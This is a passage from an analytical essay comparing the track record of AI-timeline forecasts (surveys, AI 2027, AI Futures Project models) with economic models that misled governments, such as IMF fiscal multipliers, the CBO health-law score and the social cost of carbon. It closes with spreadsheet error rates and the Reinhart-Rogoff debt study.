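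In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI and a LEAP panelist, describes making the same choice badly. He wasn't sure in early 2025 whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, and often forecast something halfway between the two trends. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He did better on the time horizon, where he forecast 6 hours by the end of 2026 and thought in October that this was on track.

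The panelists may not have had long to think about such choices. Murphy and colleagues report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and Todd calls his own forecasts rushed. Most of the superforecasters earned that title in geopolitical tournaments, where expecting little change is often wise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more by 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Todd puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025.

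However, Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too strong. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the year-end results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
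| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The survey's respondents overestimated progress on one benchmark and came very close on two. They had volunteered through social media and a newsletter, and they were far more optimistic about AI than most panels, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But that optimism didn't explain who did well, since people who expected such machines after 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them sooner.

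The biggest miss was revenue, which grew about 4.8-fold in a year. Many respondents assumed it would grow two- or threefold, as it had before, so extending the trend would have missed too. The group also struggled to predict whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill.

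### How the question moves the answer

In December 2024, for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the research project AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, 28 years before that date, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one. The survey would have badly misled anyone planning research funding around it. Hassabis said at about the time of the survey that his company might be a year and a half away, which would have been a much better guide.

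These surveys also give very different dates for milestones that should coincide. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose forecasts gave a 50% chance that unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a similar gap in the 2016 survey, where the milestones were 45 and 120 years away.

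Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. A researcher can ask for the probability that a milestone arrives within a given number of years, or for the number of years until its probability reaches a given level. Answers to both questions should reflect the same belief, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that they produced different dates in a 2019 survey. The paper left open which method is more accurate.

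AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that journalists and researchers have quoted the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations, so an official may never learn about the discrepancy. A simulation has an advantage here because, if it calculates both dates in the same run, it can't put the occupations 69 years after all the tasks they consist of unless the modelers have written in a reason.

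Even the people who run a survey can misread the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported a 23% probability of a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030. Panelists had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. That share differs from a probability, because panelists who were certain that 23% would choose the rapid scenario would also be certain that most would not. The institute corrected the text after readers pointed out the mistake.

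### The record of AI 2027

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* puts the overall pace at about 65%. A preliminary update in July raised it to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70–90% from the same group.

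The 65% depends on how the authors averaged their results. They grouped the predictions into categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Without the grouping, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Individual results also varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion by October 2025, but the scenario placed that increase in June. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%.

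Time horizons are the closest thing to a test of the group's model. They grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model, set to match the scenario's speed. But the originally published graph was drawn incorrectly, and horizons grew only 0.66 times as fast as its curve. Because of this drawing error, a reader who compared the graph with the data would have thought the model greatly overestimated growth.

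The grades are weaker evidence about models in general, because the scenario's dates came mainly from Kokotajlo's intuition. The authors also graded their own work, although they published the spreadsheet. The scenario underestimated later revenue. Todd notes that it put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

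The group's forecasts moved later and then earlier again within 19 months. The table lists Kokotajlo's medians, except in the last row, which gives the forecast shared by all the authors. The milestones differ, so only dates for the same milestone are comparable.

| Forecast made | Milestone and date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks: 2028 | |
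| December 2025 to January 2026 | Same milestone: December 2030. Automated coder: late 2029 | A new model with less early speed-up from AI |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons and a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | Automated coder: November 2027. Superhuman AI researcher: before 2029 | New inputs, mainly how much AI speeds up coding |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: probably 2027 | Evidence that AI was already speeding up research |

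The December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the April 2025 models did, largely because it assumed less speed-up from AI before coding was fully automated.

Two months later, the authors used their grades to adjust the scenario. At 65% of the predicted pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo then moved his date for the automated coder forward again, on April 2 according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

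In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up. This was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but it had less than a 4% chance under their August model. On this one measure, the scenario, which was based largely on intuition, came closer than the more careful model that replaced it. However, the 1.7 figure is itself an estimate, and at the low end of METR's range, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2-fold.

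If a minister had funded a testing agency in January 2026 and it took three years to set up, it would have opened in January 2029, well before Kokotajlo's median at the time of late 2029 for the automated coder. By August, that median had moved to more than a year before the agency would open. An informal adviser who said "within a few years, possibly much sooner" would have given the minister less false comfort in January but, with no date to revise, would also have given no sign in August that the evidence had changed.

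### Forecasts made in words

Company leaders have made some of the best-known informal forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked only one as correct, the prediction about an Olympiad gold medal. The misses include predictions by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

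Todd is much kinder to these leaders. He thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who read "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The two assessments differ partly because the site marks forecasts as hits or misses, so a prediction that comes true a few months late counts the same as one that never does. For a government preparing for AI, a few months may not matter. A weakness of Todd's rule is that he made it up after seeing what had happened, while someone in early 2025 would have had to guess how much to discount the leaders' claims. The site also deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably bolder than what an adviser would tell a minister in private.

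The remaining wrong forecast shows how informal advice can harm policy. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. A health ministry that followed this advice would have been short of radiologists in 2021. Hinton's authority made the advice persuasive, even though he used no formula or probability.

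Sceptics have also made mistakes that can be checked against outcomes. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's rapid advance in mathematics. Todd recounts that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI companies, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd adds that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems besides OpenAI's Millennium result.

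It is often harder to tell whether a forecast in words came true. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months the prediction seemed to have failed, but a closer look showed that the case was ambiguous. *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, gives itself partial credit in such cases. Lee reports that it counted two of its ten predictions from 2025 as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Its latest list ends with "AGI 2027", short for artificial general intelligence, but doesn't define the term, so we can't tell how much this forecast disagrees with that of LEAP's experts. They gave 2050 as their median year for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, using a detailed definition that covers nearly all professional work that isn't physical.

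The strongest evidence for informal judgment is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that describes the next five years as a story, without probabilities. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists what it got right. The essay predicted that language models would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then become agents. It also predicted the approximate computing power of the largest training run in 2024. Kokotajlo wrote it alone at a weekend workshop, while *AI 2027* took a team months. But people still discuss this essay because its predictions turned out well, and nobody has counted the similar essays whose predictions didn't.

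### A good record on technology may not extend to politics

Nardo argues that forecasters like Kokotajlo earned their reputations by predicting what AI could do, largely by taking steady trends seriously even when they implied strange outcomes. What happens next will depend more on politics, the economy and culture, which Nardo thinks are much harder to predict. For example, no one can tell from a graph whether the US and China will negotiate over AI.

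The 2021 essay supports this. Kokotajlo expected a surge of AI propaganda, which he now says was smaller than he had feared. He also wrongly expected the internet to split into separate ideological zones and AI to change people's political views. In *AI 2027*, China brings its AI companies and computing power together by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. The AI Digest survey also supports this. Its respondents predicted benchmark results well, but they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the figure was about 0.6%.

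The evidence is limited, and much of it concerns one person's forecasts. It also gives governments little reason to prefer informal judgment on politics, since most of Kokotajlo's political mistakes were in prose. The 2022 tournament also casts doubt on using short-term accuracy to choose whom to trust, because participants who did better on the 38 settled questions didn't consistently give higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks to humanity.

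The AI Futures Project mostly leaves politics out of its models. Its November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. In the same post, the project calls for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement, which would make the forecast wrong if governments brought them about.

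## How did wrong assumptions in economic models mislead governments?

The AI forecasts that matter most can't be checked yet, but governments have relied on economic models long enough for some of the results to be known. In the four cases below, the arithmetic was sound but depended on an assumption that was wrong, untestable or hard for outsiders to see. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's research on public debt, by contrast, became notorious for a spreadsheet error.

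### Austerity in Europe

A fiscal multiplier is the change in a country's output for each unit of change in government spending or taxes. If the multiplier is 0.5, spending cuts worth 1% of GDP lower GDP by 0.5%. In 2010 many European governments planned large spending cuts and tax rises, which economists call fiscal consolidation. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had to estimate how much these plans would slow growth.

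Its forecasters didn't state a multiplier. Their models implied one, which varied with the type of cut and the state of the economy. Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, worked backwards from the forecasters' mistakes. They took the IMF's April 2010 forecasts for 26 European economies and fitted this equation:

growth forecast error = α + β × planned consolidation

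The forecast error is actual growth over 2010 and 2011 minus predicted growth. Planned consolidation is the expected improvement in the government's budget balance, as a percentage of GDP, after removing the effects of the business cycle. If the forecasters had used the right multiplier, the forecast error would not have depended on planned consolidation, and β would have been zero. Instead, β was −1.095, which means that for each extra percentage point of planned consolidation, GDP ended up about 1.1% lower than forecast.

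Blanchard and Leigh think the forecasters' multipliers averaged about 0.5 because that was the usual estimate in pre-crisis studies. Adding the error of 1.1 gives about 1.6, though they conclude only that the true multiplier was "substantially above 1". A government planning cuts of 3% of GDP would expect to lose 1.5% of GDP with a multiplier of 0.5, but 4.8% with a multiplier of 1.6.

The average forecast error did not reveal this problem, because growth across the 26 economies was about 0.2 percentage points higher than predicted. The forecasts were too optimistic for the countries that planned the deepest cuts, whose governments most needed to know how much those cuts would reduce growth.

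| Forecasts tested | β |
|---|---|
| 26 European economies, 2010–11 | −1.10 |
| The same without Germany and Greece | −0.78 |
| The same without five countries in IMF programs | −0.81 |
| All advanced economies, 2010–11 | −0.54 (not statistically significant) |
| European economies, forecasts made in 2012 | −0.36 |
| European economies, 1997–2008 | −0.08 |

The last row suggests that the assumed multiplier had worked well in normal times. It failed when central banks had already lowered interest rates almost to zero and could do little more to offset budget cuts.

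Other economists dispute the size of the error. *Planned Fiscal Consolidation and Under-Estimated Multipliers* repeated the exercise with European Commission forecasts and found that they seriously underestimated the multiplier mainly in 2011, and that the true multiplier never exceeded one. VoxEU cites research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suggesting that the result depends on including Greece. Forecasters may also have overcorrected. *Fiscal policy and growth forecasts in the EU* (2021) found that they overestimated multipliers between 2013 and 2018.

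Greece's 2010 rescue program was meant to restore market confidence and lay the foundations for growth through "strong and sustained fiscal consolidation", according to the IMF's *Ex Post Evaluation of Exceptional Access Under the 2010 Stand-By Arrangement*. *Greece*, a commentary on that evaluation, reports that by the end of 2012 the country's GDP was 17% below its 2009 level and unemployment had reached 25%. It adds that the IMF admitted underestimating the fiscal multipliers.

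Informal advice in 2010 conflicted. Jean-Claude Trichet, the president of the European Central Bank, called it "an error to think that fiscal austerity is a threat to growth". That implies a multiplier of about zero or less, which is further from the later estimates than the IMF's 0.5. Others argued that cuts would hurt the economy more than usual because interest rates were so low and households and firms were short of credit. Their advice would have informed a finance minister better than the IMF's forecasts did, while Trichet's would have been worse than the forecasts. Blanchard and Leigh also warn that governments can't decide how fast to cut from the multiplier alone, since high debt may force them to act anyway.

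### The US stimulus chart

In January 2009, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, two economists advising President-elect Barack Obama, estimated the effects of a stimulus package of about $775 billion. They assumed that the central bank would keep interest rates near zero, and used multipliers that rose to about 1.6 for government purchases and 1 for tax cuts. They calculated that the package would raise GDP by 3.7% and employment by about 3.7 million by the end of 2010. A chart showed unemployment at 7.0% with the package and 8.8% without it.

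Unemployment was 10% in December 2009. A chart from the Senate Finance Committee (2010) put it at 9.6% the following summer, higher than even the forecast for no stimulus. The House Ways and Means Committee's *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010) called the Romer/Bernstein report "now infamous" and used it to argue that the stimulus had failed, while Democrats were considering another stimulus bill.

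But the chart couldn't show whether the stimulus had failed. The multipliers produced the 1.8-percentage-point gap between the two lines, while the height of the lines depended on a separate assumption about how bad the recession would have been without the package. Unemployment was 9.6% in the summer of 2010. Without the package, it would have been about 11.4% if the package lowered it by 1.8 points, or still 9.6% if the package did nothing. Both are consistent with what happened, and nobody can observe the economy without the package. A footnote to the report mentioned that some private forecasters expected unemployment of up to 11% without a plan, but the chart had only one line for that case.

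Romer and Bernstein warned of large margins of error and gave a range of 3.3 to 4.1 million for their jobs estimate, but no range for their unemployment projections. In February 2009, the Joint Economic Committee's *Romer and Bernstein Analysis of Stimulus Effects* objected that the analysis offered "no useful standard against which to measure results of stimulus", and that its multipliers were based on data from very different conditions. Within a year, politicians were using the analysis as a standard anyway.

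The critics who wanted a larger package also used numbers. The economist Paul Krugman thought the plan would close only about a third of the gap between what the economy could produce and what it could sell. The American Prospect's *Arguing Stimulus* explains that Obama's team was instead asking whether the plan would meet his promise of 3 million jobs. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, expected unemployment above 10% without a package, which was probably closer to the truth. But it expected about 7% after two years with one, missing the actual rate by as much as the official chart did.

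If an adviser had said only that the recession would be severe and that spending would help, opponents would have had no charted forecast to cite a year later, but Congress would also have had no basis for choosing between $400 billion and $1.2 trillion. The chart probably did more harm to the later debate than to the original decision, because the jobs target came first and the calculation was used to check that the package would meet it.

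### One score for a health-care law

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills will cost the US government. In a March 2010 letter, it estimated that President Obama's health-care legislation would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The 25-page letter gave no range for this figure and did not explain how the CBO calculated it. The *New York Times* reported the figure without questioning it. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, uses the estimate as a leading example of official forecasts that express far more certainty than their assumptions can support.

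The $138 billion saving was a small difference between much larger sums. The *Times* put the cost of the new insurance coverage at $940 billion. If that cost had been 15% higher and nothing else had changed, the saving would have disappeared. The CBO did give a range for the decade after 2019, explaining that the uncertainties were too great for yearly figures. Manski sees no good reason for the CBO to be certain about the first ten years and uncertain afterward, because doctors and patients could change their behavior soon after the law passed.

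Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the CBO, made different assumptions and calculated that the law would increase deficits by $562 billion. He gave no range either. Manski calls such a pair of estimates "dueling certitudes". The economist Alan Auerbach had written that an honest estimate of a tax change's effect on revenue could often be half or twice the official one. Applying that rule to the CBO's figure gives a saving of between $69 billion and $276 billion, which still excludes the increase Holtz-Eakin calculated. A range helps legislators only if it covers the assumptions that people disagree about.

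It isn't clear that the score misled Congress, because its accuracy is hard to check when nobody can observe the budget without the law. Gleckman reports in *CBO Has No Idea What Repeal of the ACA Means* that the CBO later expected repeal to add either $137 billion or $353 billion to the debt between 2016 and 2025, depending on whether it counted effects on the wider economy. Both figures are consistent with the 2010 score's finding that the law saved money, but they leave the amount very uncertain. The law's supporters quoted these figures, while its critics quoted the CBO's finding that repeal would raise economic output.

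Informal judgment was a weak alternative here. The US health department also published single figures, but warned in words that the true costs might lie outside the range of everyone's estimates. This was more candid than the CBO's letter, but legislators couldn't tell from it whether a saving was likely. Without an official score, each party could have relied on its own economists, and Manski credits the CBO with an "admirable reputation for impartiality". But *The Congressional Budget Office and the Demand for Pseudoscience* argues that Congress gamed the scoring of this law, as it had with the tax cuts of 2001.

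Manski proposes that the CBO publish a low and a high score for each bill. People who had worked in Washington told him that Congress wouldn't like this. He repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, that President Lyndon Johnson told an economist who offered a range, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." British government departments already have to give upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of proposed laws.

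### The price of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the harm, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies use it to judge whether climate rules are worth their cost. The government computed it with integrated assessment models, which convert emissions into warming, warming into lost GDP, and future losses into a value today. The government's central estimate was $21 a ton in 2010 and $33 in 2013. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, calls such models "close to useless" for policy, mainly because of two inputs.

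One is the discount rate, which determines how much a future loss counts today. A standard formula for it is:

R = δ + η × g

The discount rate is δ + ηg, where δ is how much less people value welfare simply because it comes later, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Nicholas Stern chose a δ of about 0 and an η of 1 on ethical grounds. William Nordhaus chose a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2 to match market data. If consumption grows by 2% a year, Stern's rate is 2% and Nordhaus's is 5.5%. A loss of $100 a century from now is worth $13.80 today at Stern's rate and 47 cents at Nordhaus's. Largely for this reason, Stern's work implied a social cost of carbon above $200 a ton and Nordhaus's about $20 or less. Pindyck argues that if they had swapped inputs, each would have reached roughly the other's answer, and that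 economics can't settle the ethical question.

The other input is the damage function, which gives the share of GDP lost at each level of warming. Nordhaus's has this form, where T is warming in degrees Celsius and L is the share of GDP that remains:

L = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

Pindyck points out that no theory supports this shape and no data exist to estimate its parameters at high temperatures. Modelers choose values that give small losses for small amounts of warming, then use the same curve for much larger amounts. Suppose a modeler sets π₁ to zero and picks π₂ so that GDP falls by 3% at 3°C. The loss at 6°C is then 11%. If the modeler replaces T² with T⁴ and again matches the 3% loss, the two curves differ by less than a percentage point up to 3°C, but the loss at 6°C is 33%. Some modelers support their choices by citing loss estimates from the UN's climate panel, but the panel took those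 estimates from a survey of such models.

The government tried to represent uncertainty by running three models 150,000 times for each discount rate, with varying climate and economic inputs. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), Pindyck objects that random draws assume the equations are right. When the equations are also in doubt, he thinks changing a few key inputs one at a time and showing the effects is more informative. He would replace the models with experts' rough probabilities for a climate catastrophe and its cost, which would still be a quantitative forecast but one based on expert judgment.

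Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, defend the models by describing what agencies did without an official figure for the damage from carbon emissions. When the US road safety agency set fuel economy standards for light trucks in 2006, it judged the damage "too uncertain" to value. It left the benefit of lower emissions out of its calculation, in effect setting it to zero. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008 because the value was "certainly not zero". The agency's informal judgment, made without a model, produced a worse number than most of the models did.

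Metcalf and Stock also doubted that a panel of experts barred from using these models could show how it had reached its figure. Governments usually choose such panels to balance opinions, which encourages political bargaining. They also thought that no major rule had depended on the official figure by 2015. Most energy-efficiency rules were worth their cost for the energy savings alone, and the largest rule to use the figure would have passed with a carbon value of zero because it also reduced other pollution. If they were right, the models' flaws had not yet led to a worse decision. Pindyck himself saw a case for starting with a carbon tax at the official figure and revising it later.

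### When officials relied on words

Some of the most damaging economic forecasts contained no number for anyone to question. In early 2007, more and more US borrowers with poor credit were failing to repay their "subprime" mortgages. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, told Congress on March 28 that the effect on the broader economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained" (Bernanke 2007, *The economic outlook*). He reasoned that the riskiest loans made up slightly less than 10% of mortgages and that other borrowers were still paying. On May 17 he again said that he expected no significant spillovers to the economy or the financial system (Bernanke 2007).

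Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson gave similar assurances. *Changing their subprime tune* (Henn, 2007) reported that by October both men had changed their statements and saw a significant risk to the economy. Senator Charles Schumer later told Bernanke at a Joint Economic Committee hearing that the subprime trouble had proved to be "a contagion". The initial judgment affected policy. In March 2007 the Federal Reserve was holding its interest rate at 5.25% and still considered inflation its main concern.

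Bernanke's assurance rested on the assumption that losses on a small share of mortgages would stay small for everyone else, which was as fragile as any assumption in the models. He mentioned the risk of a worse housing slump, but "likely" could have meant a 60% or a 95% chance of containment. If he had stated a probability, banks and legislators would have known how much risk he saw, though the assumption would have been no better. The case also isn't a clean comparison between informal judgment and models, because the Federal Reserve has a large economic model of its own and it is unclear from his testimony how far he relied on it.

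### How far AI timeline models resemble these

The four models went wrong, or risked going wrong, in much the same way. Someone had to choose an input that the available data couldn't test, the calculation turned that choice into a single figure, and the figure reached people who already had a use for it. Manski describes two studies from the 1990s that estimated the cost of reducing US cocaine use by 1% by controlling supply in the countries that produce it. One estimated $783 million, and the other a few tens of millions. The head of US drug policy cited the first to argue for treatment, and a congressman cited the second to argue for intercepting drugs. A National Research Council review found neither study sound enough to use.

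AI timeline models share the first part of this problem. Modelers use judgment to set the time horizon that an automated coder needs, as they do to set the loss of GDP at 6°C of warming. In both cases, they fit a curve to the data they have and extrapolate far beyond it. Kokotajlo and Lifland got different dates from the same model, just as Stern and Nordhaus reached different carbon prices largely because they chose different inputs. Pindyck's complaint about random draws also applies, since running a model with randomly drawn inputs can't reveal a cause that the model leaves out.

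The multiplier offers a closer parallel. Forecasters applied a value that had worked in normal times after conditions had changed. A modeler takes the same risk by extending the pace of AI progress from years when AI did little AI research. The stimulus chart suggests another risk. An official might use a timeline model to estimate how much a policy would delay a milestone, and that estimate could be about right even if the forecast dates with and without the policy were both wrong. If the milestone then arrived earlier than forecast, critics could wrongly conclude that the policy had failed.

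However, AI modelers are more open about their assumptions than the IMF's forecasters were. Blanchard and Leigh had to use a regression to infer the multiplier the IMF's forecasters had assumed, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland publish their inputs and disagree about them in public. AI forecasts also have less official force. US agencies need figures because they must weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, as does the CBO because it must score bills, but a ministry can prepare for advanced AI without adopting a date for its arrival.

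AI forecasts also differ from economic models in how they can be tested. Blanchard and Leigh could compare 26 economies over the same two years, but the first automated coder will arrive only once, so forecasts of its date can be checked against only one case. But new measurements of AI contradicted the AI Futures Project's August 2026 model within three months, while a damage function for 6°C of warming may go untested for a century. A government that uses an AI forecast can therefore correct some mistakes sooner than climate officials can, if it hasn't already committed to the first date it received.

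## How often do spreadsheets contain errors, and how much do the errors matter?

The economic models that misled governments mostly had correct arithmetic but doubtful assumptions. Models can also contain plain mistakes, such as a formula that averages the wrong rows. Most large spreadsheets contain at least one such mistake, but many of these mistakes don't change anything important.

People often confuse three measures: the share of spreadsheets with any error, the share of cells that are wrong, and the share of errors that change a result. A spreadsheet with one wrong cell in 1,000 counts as faulty on the first measure, has an error rate of 0.1% on the second, and may still give the right answer.

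### What the audits found

*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) collected seven audits of spreadsheets that organizations were using. The auditors found errors in 24% of the 367 files overall, but in 91% of the 54 files in the audits from 1997 onwards. Most of this difference comes from a 1992 audit of 273 files, which reported only errors large enough to justify a demand for more tax. Panko also thinks most of the older methods missed the majority of errors. But 54 files is a small sample, and companies may have asked for audits of the files they trusted least.

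In laboratory experiments, about 1,000 people built spreadsheets from written problems with known answers, so researchers could catch every error. They found errors in 51% of the spreadsheets, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. In one experiment, the median participant estimated a 10% chance of having made a mistake, but 86% of participants had made one. Business students with at least 250 hours of practice did not make significantly fewer errors than beginners.

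These studies provide little evidence about how much the errors matter. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) examined this question by auditing 25 working spreadsheets from five organizations. Two researchers checked each file independently and then asked its developer about anything suspicious. They raised 381 issues, of which 117 turned out to be errors, and nine files had no errors.

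Correcting 47 of the 117 errors changed no number, often because the wrong cell happened to hold the same value as the right one. The other 70 errors were in 11 of the 25 files. The researchers could express 66 of them as a percentage change; 47 of those changed the affected figure by less than 10%, and four changed it by more than 100%. The largest error in money terms was about $110 million. Overall, 64% of the files contained an error, and 44% contained one that changed a number, though not always an important one.

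Spreadsheets with more at stake weren't more reliable. One of the best was used to schedule nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where a mistake would have been easy to spot. A financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating billions of dollars in tax were hard to understand and prone to errors.

Audits like these also miss errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports that inspectors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each file in the same group's earlier study of 50 spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues add that checking a spreadsheet can't reveal whether its developer set up the problem wrongly, which may be the most damaging mistake.

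The headline error rates are also repeated more widely than the evidence behind them justifies. Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Spreadsheet quality assurance*, reviewed 122 papers and repeated an earlier finding that about 94% of spreadsheets in use contain faults. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites the same percentage from a review by Panko that covered just 88 spreadsheets. By contrast, *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) puts the share of spreadsheets with a "show stopper" error at only about 5%.

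### Why large models almost always contain a mistake

Suppose each formula has a probability e of being wrong. The chance that it is right is 1 − e, and the chance that all n formulas are right is (1 − e)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − e)^n

| Number of formulas | 0.1% wrong | 1% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

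The rates in the table are realistic. The few field audits Panko found that counted wrong cells had error rates of 0.4% to 2.5%, and the earlier audit of 50 spreadsheets found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong formula doesn't make another more likely to be wrong. Copying breaks this assumption because a copied formula carries its error with it. In the audit of 50 spreadsheets, a single mistake affected about 10 cells on average. Suppose 1,000 formulas are 100 different ones, each copied into 10 cells, and each original has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is then 63%, rather than more than 99.9%. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) therefore counts only unique formulas, and calculates that each spreadsheet in a real set had a 78% to 97% chance of containing an error.

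Errors also cluster because some developers are more careful than others. Two of the 25 files that Powell and colleagues audited contained 66 of the 117 errors, while all five files from one small consulting company had none. If every developer got 1% of formulas wrong, a 100-formula spreadsheet would have a 63% chance of containing an error. If half of developers got 2% wrong and the other half got none wrong, the average error rate would still be 1%, but that chance would fall to 43%.

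The chance of a serious error is much lower. In the same audit, about 16% of errors changed a figure by 10% or more. If that share held elsewhere, a model with 100 formulas and a 1% error rate would have about a 15% chance of containing at least one error that large.

### Public debt and growth

In January 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*. They grouped annual data on 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 by each country's public debt as a share of GDP. Average growth was about 3% to 4% a year in the three groups with lower debt, but −0.1% where debt exceeded 90% of GDP.

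Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce this result from the public data, so they asked for the original spreadsheet. Using all the data and counting every year equally, they calculated average growth of 2.2% above the 90% line. They traced the difference mainly to three causes:

- **The spreadsheet slip.** A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49. This left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
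- **Excluded data.** Reinhart and Rogoff left out the first years after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. New Zealand's economy had grown by 7.7%, 11.9% and 10.8% in three of its four missing years. They kept those years for the United States, whose economy had mostly been shrinking.
- **Weighting.** They averaged each country's growth first and then averaged the countries. New Zealand had only one remaining year of high debt, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That year counted as much as 19 years of British growth.

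| Included in the calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 2.2% |
| Slip only | 1.9% |
| Excluded data only | 1.9% |
| Weighting only | 1.9% |
| Slip and excluded data | 1.7% |
| Slip and weighting | 1.4% |
| Excluded data and weighting | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a copying mistake | −0.1% |

Each cause changes the average little on its own, but the excluded data and the weighting together change it a lot, because the exclusion leaves New Zealand with a single terrible year and the weighting makes that year a large part of the average. Each cause's share of the change therefore depends on the order in which the causes enter the calculation. Averaged over all possible orders, the weighting accounts for about 1.0 of the 2.3 percentage points, the excluded data for 0.9 and the slip for 0.3. The remaining 0.1 comes from someone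 copying New Zealand's figure as −7.9% instead of −7.6%.

Correcting only the spreadsheet error would have raised the published growth figure from −0.1% to about 0.3%, which would still have looked like a collapse in growth. New Statesman's *Reinhart and Rogoff* called the error the most painful of the three problems but the least important. The other two were choices, and at least one is debatable. Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year elsewhere, because a country's growth in one year is related to its growth in the next.

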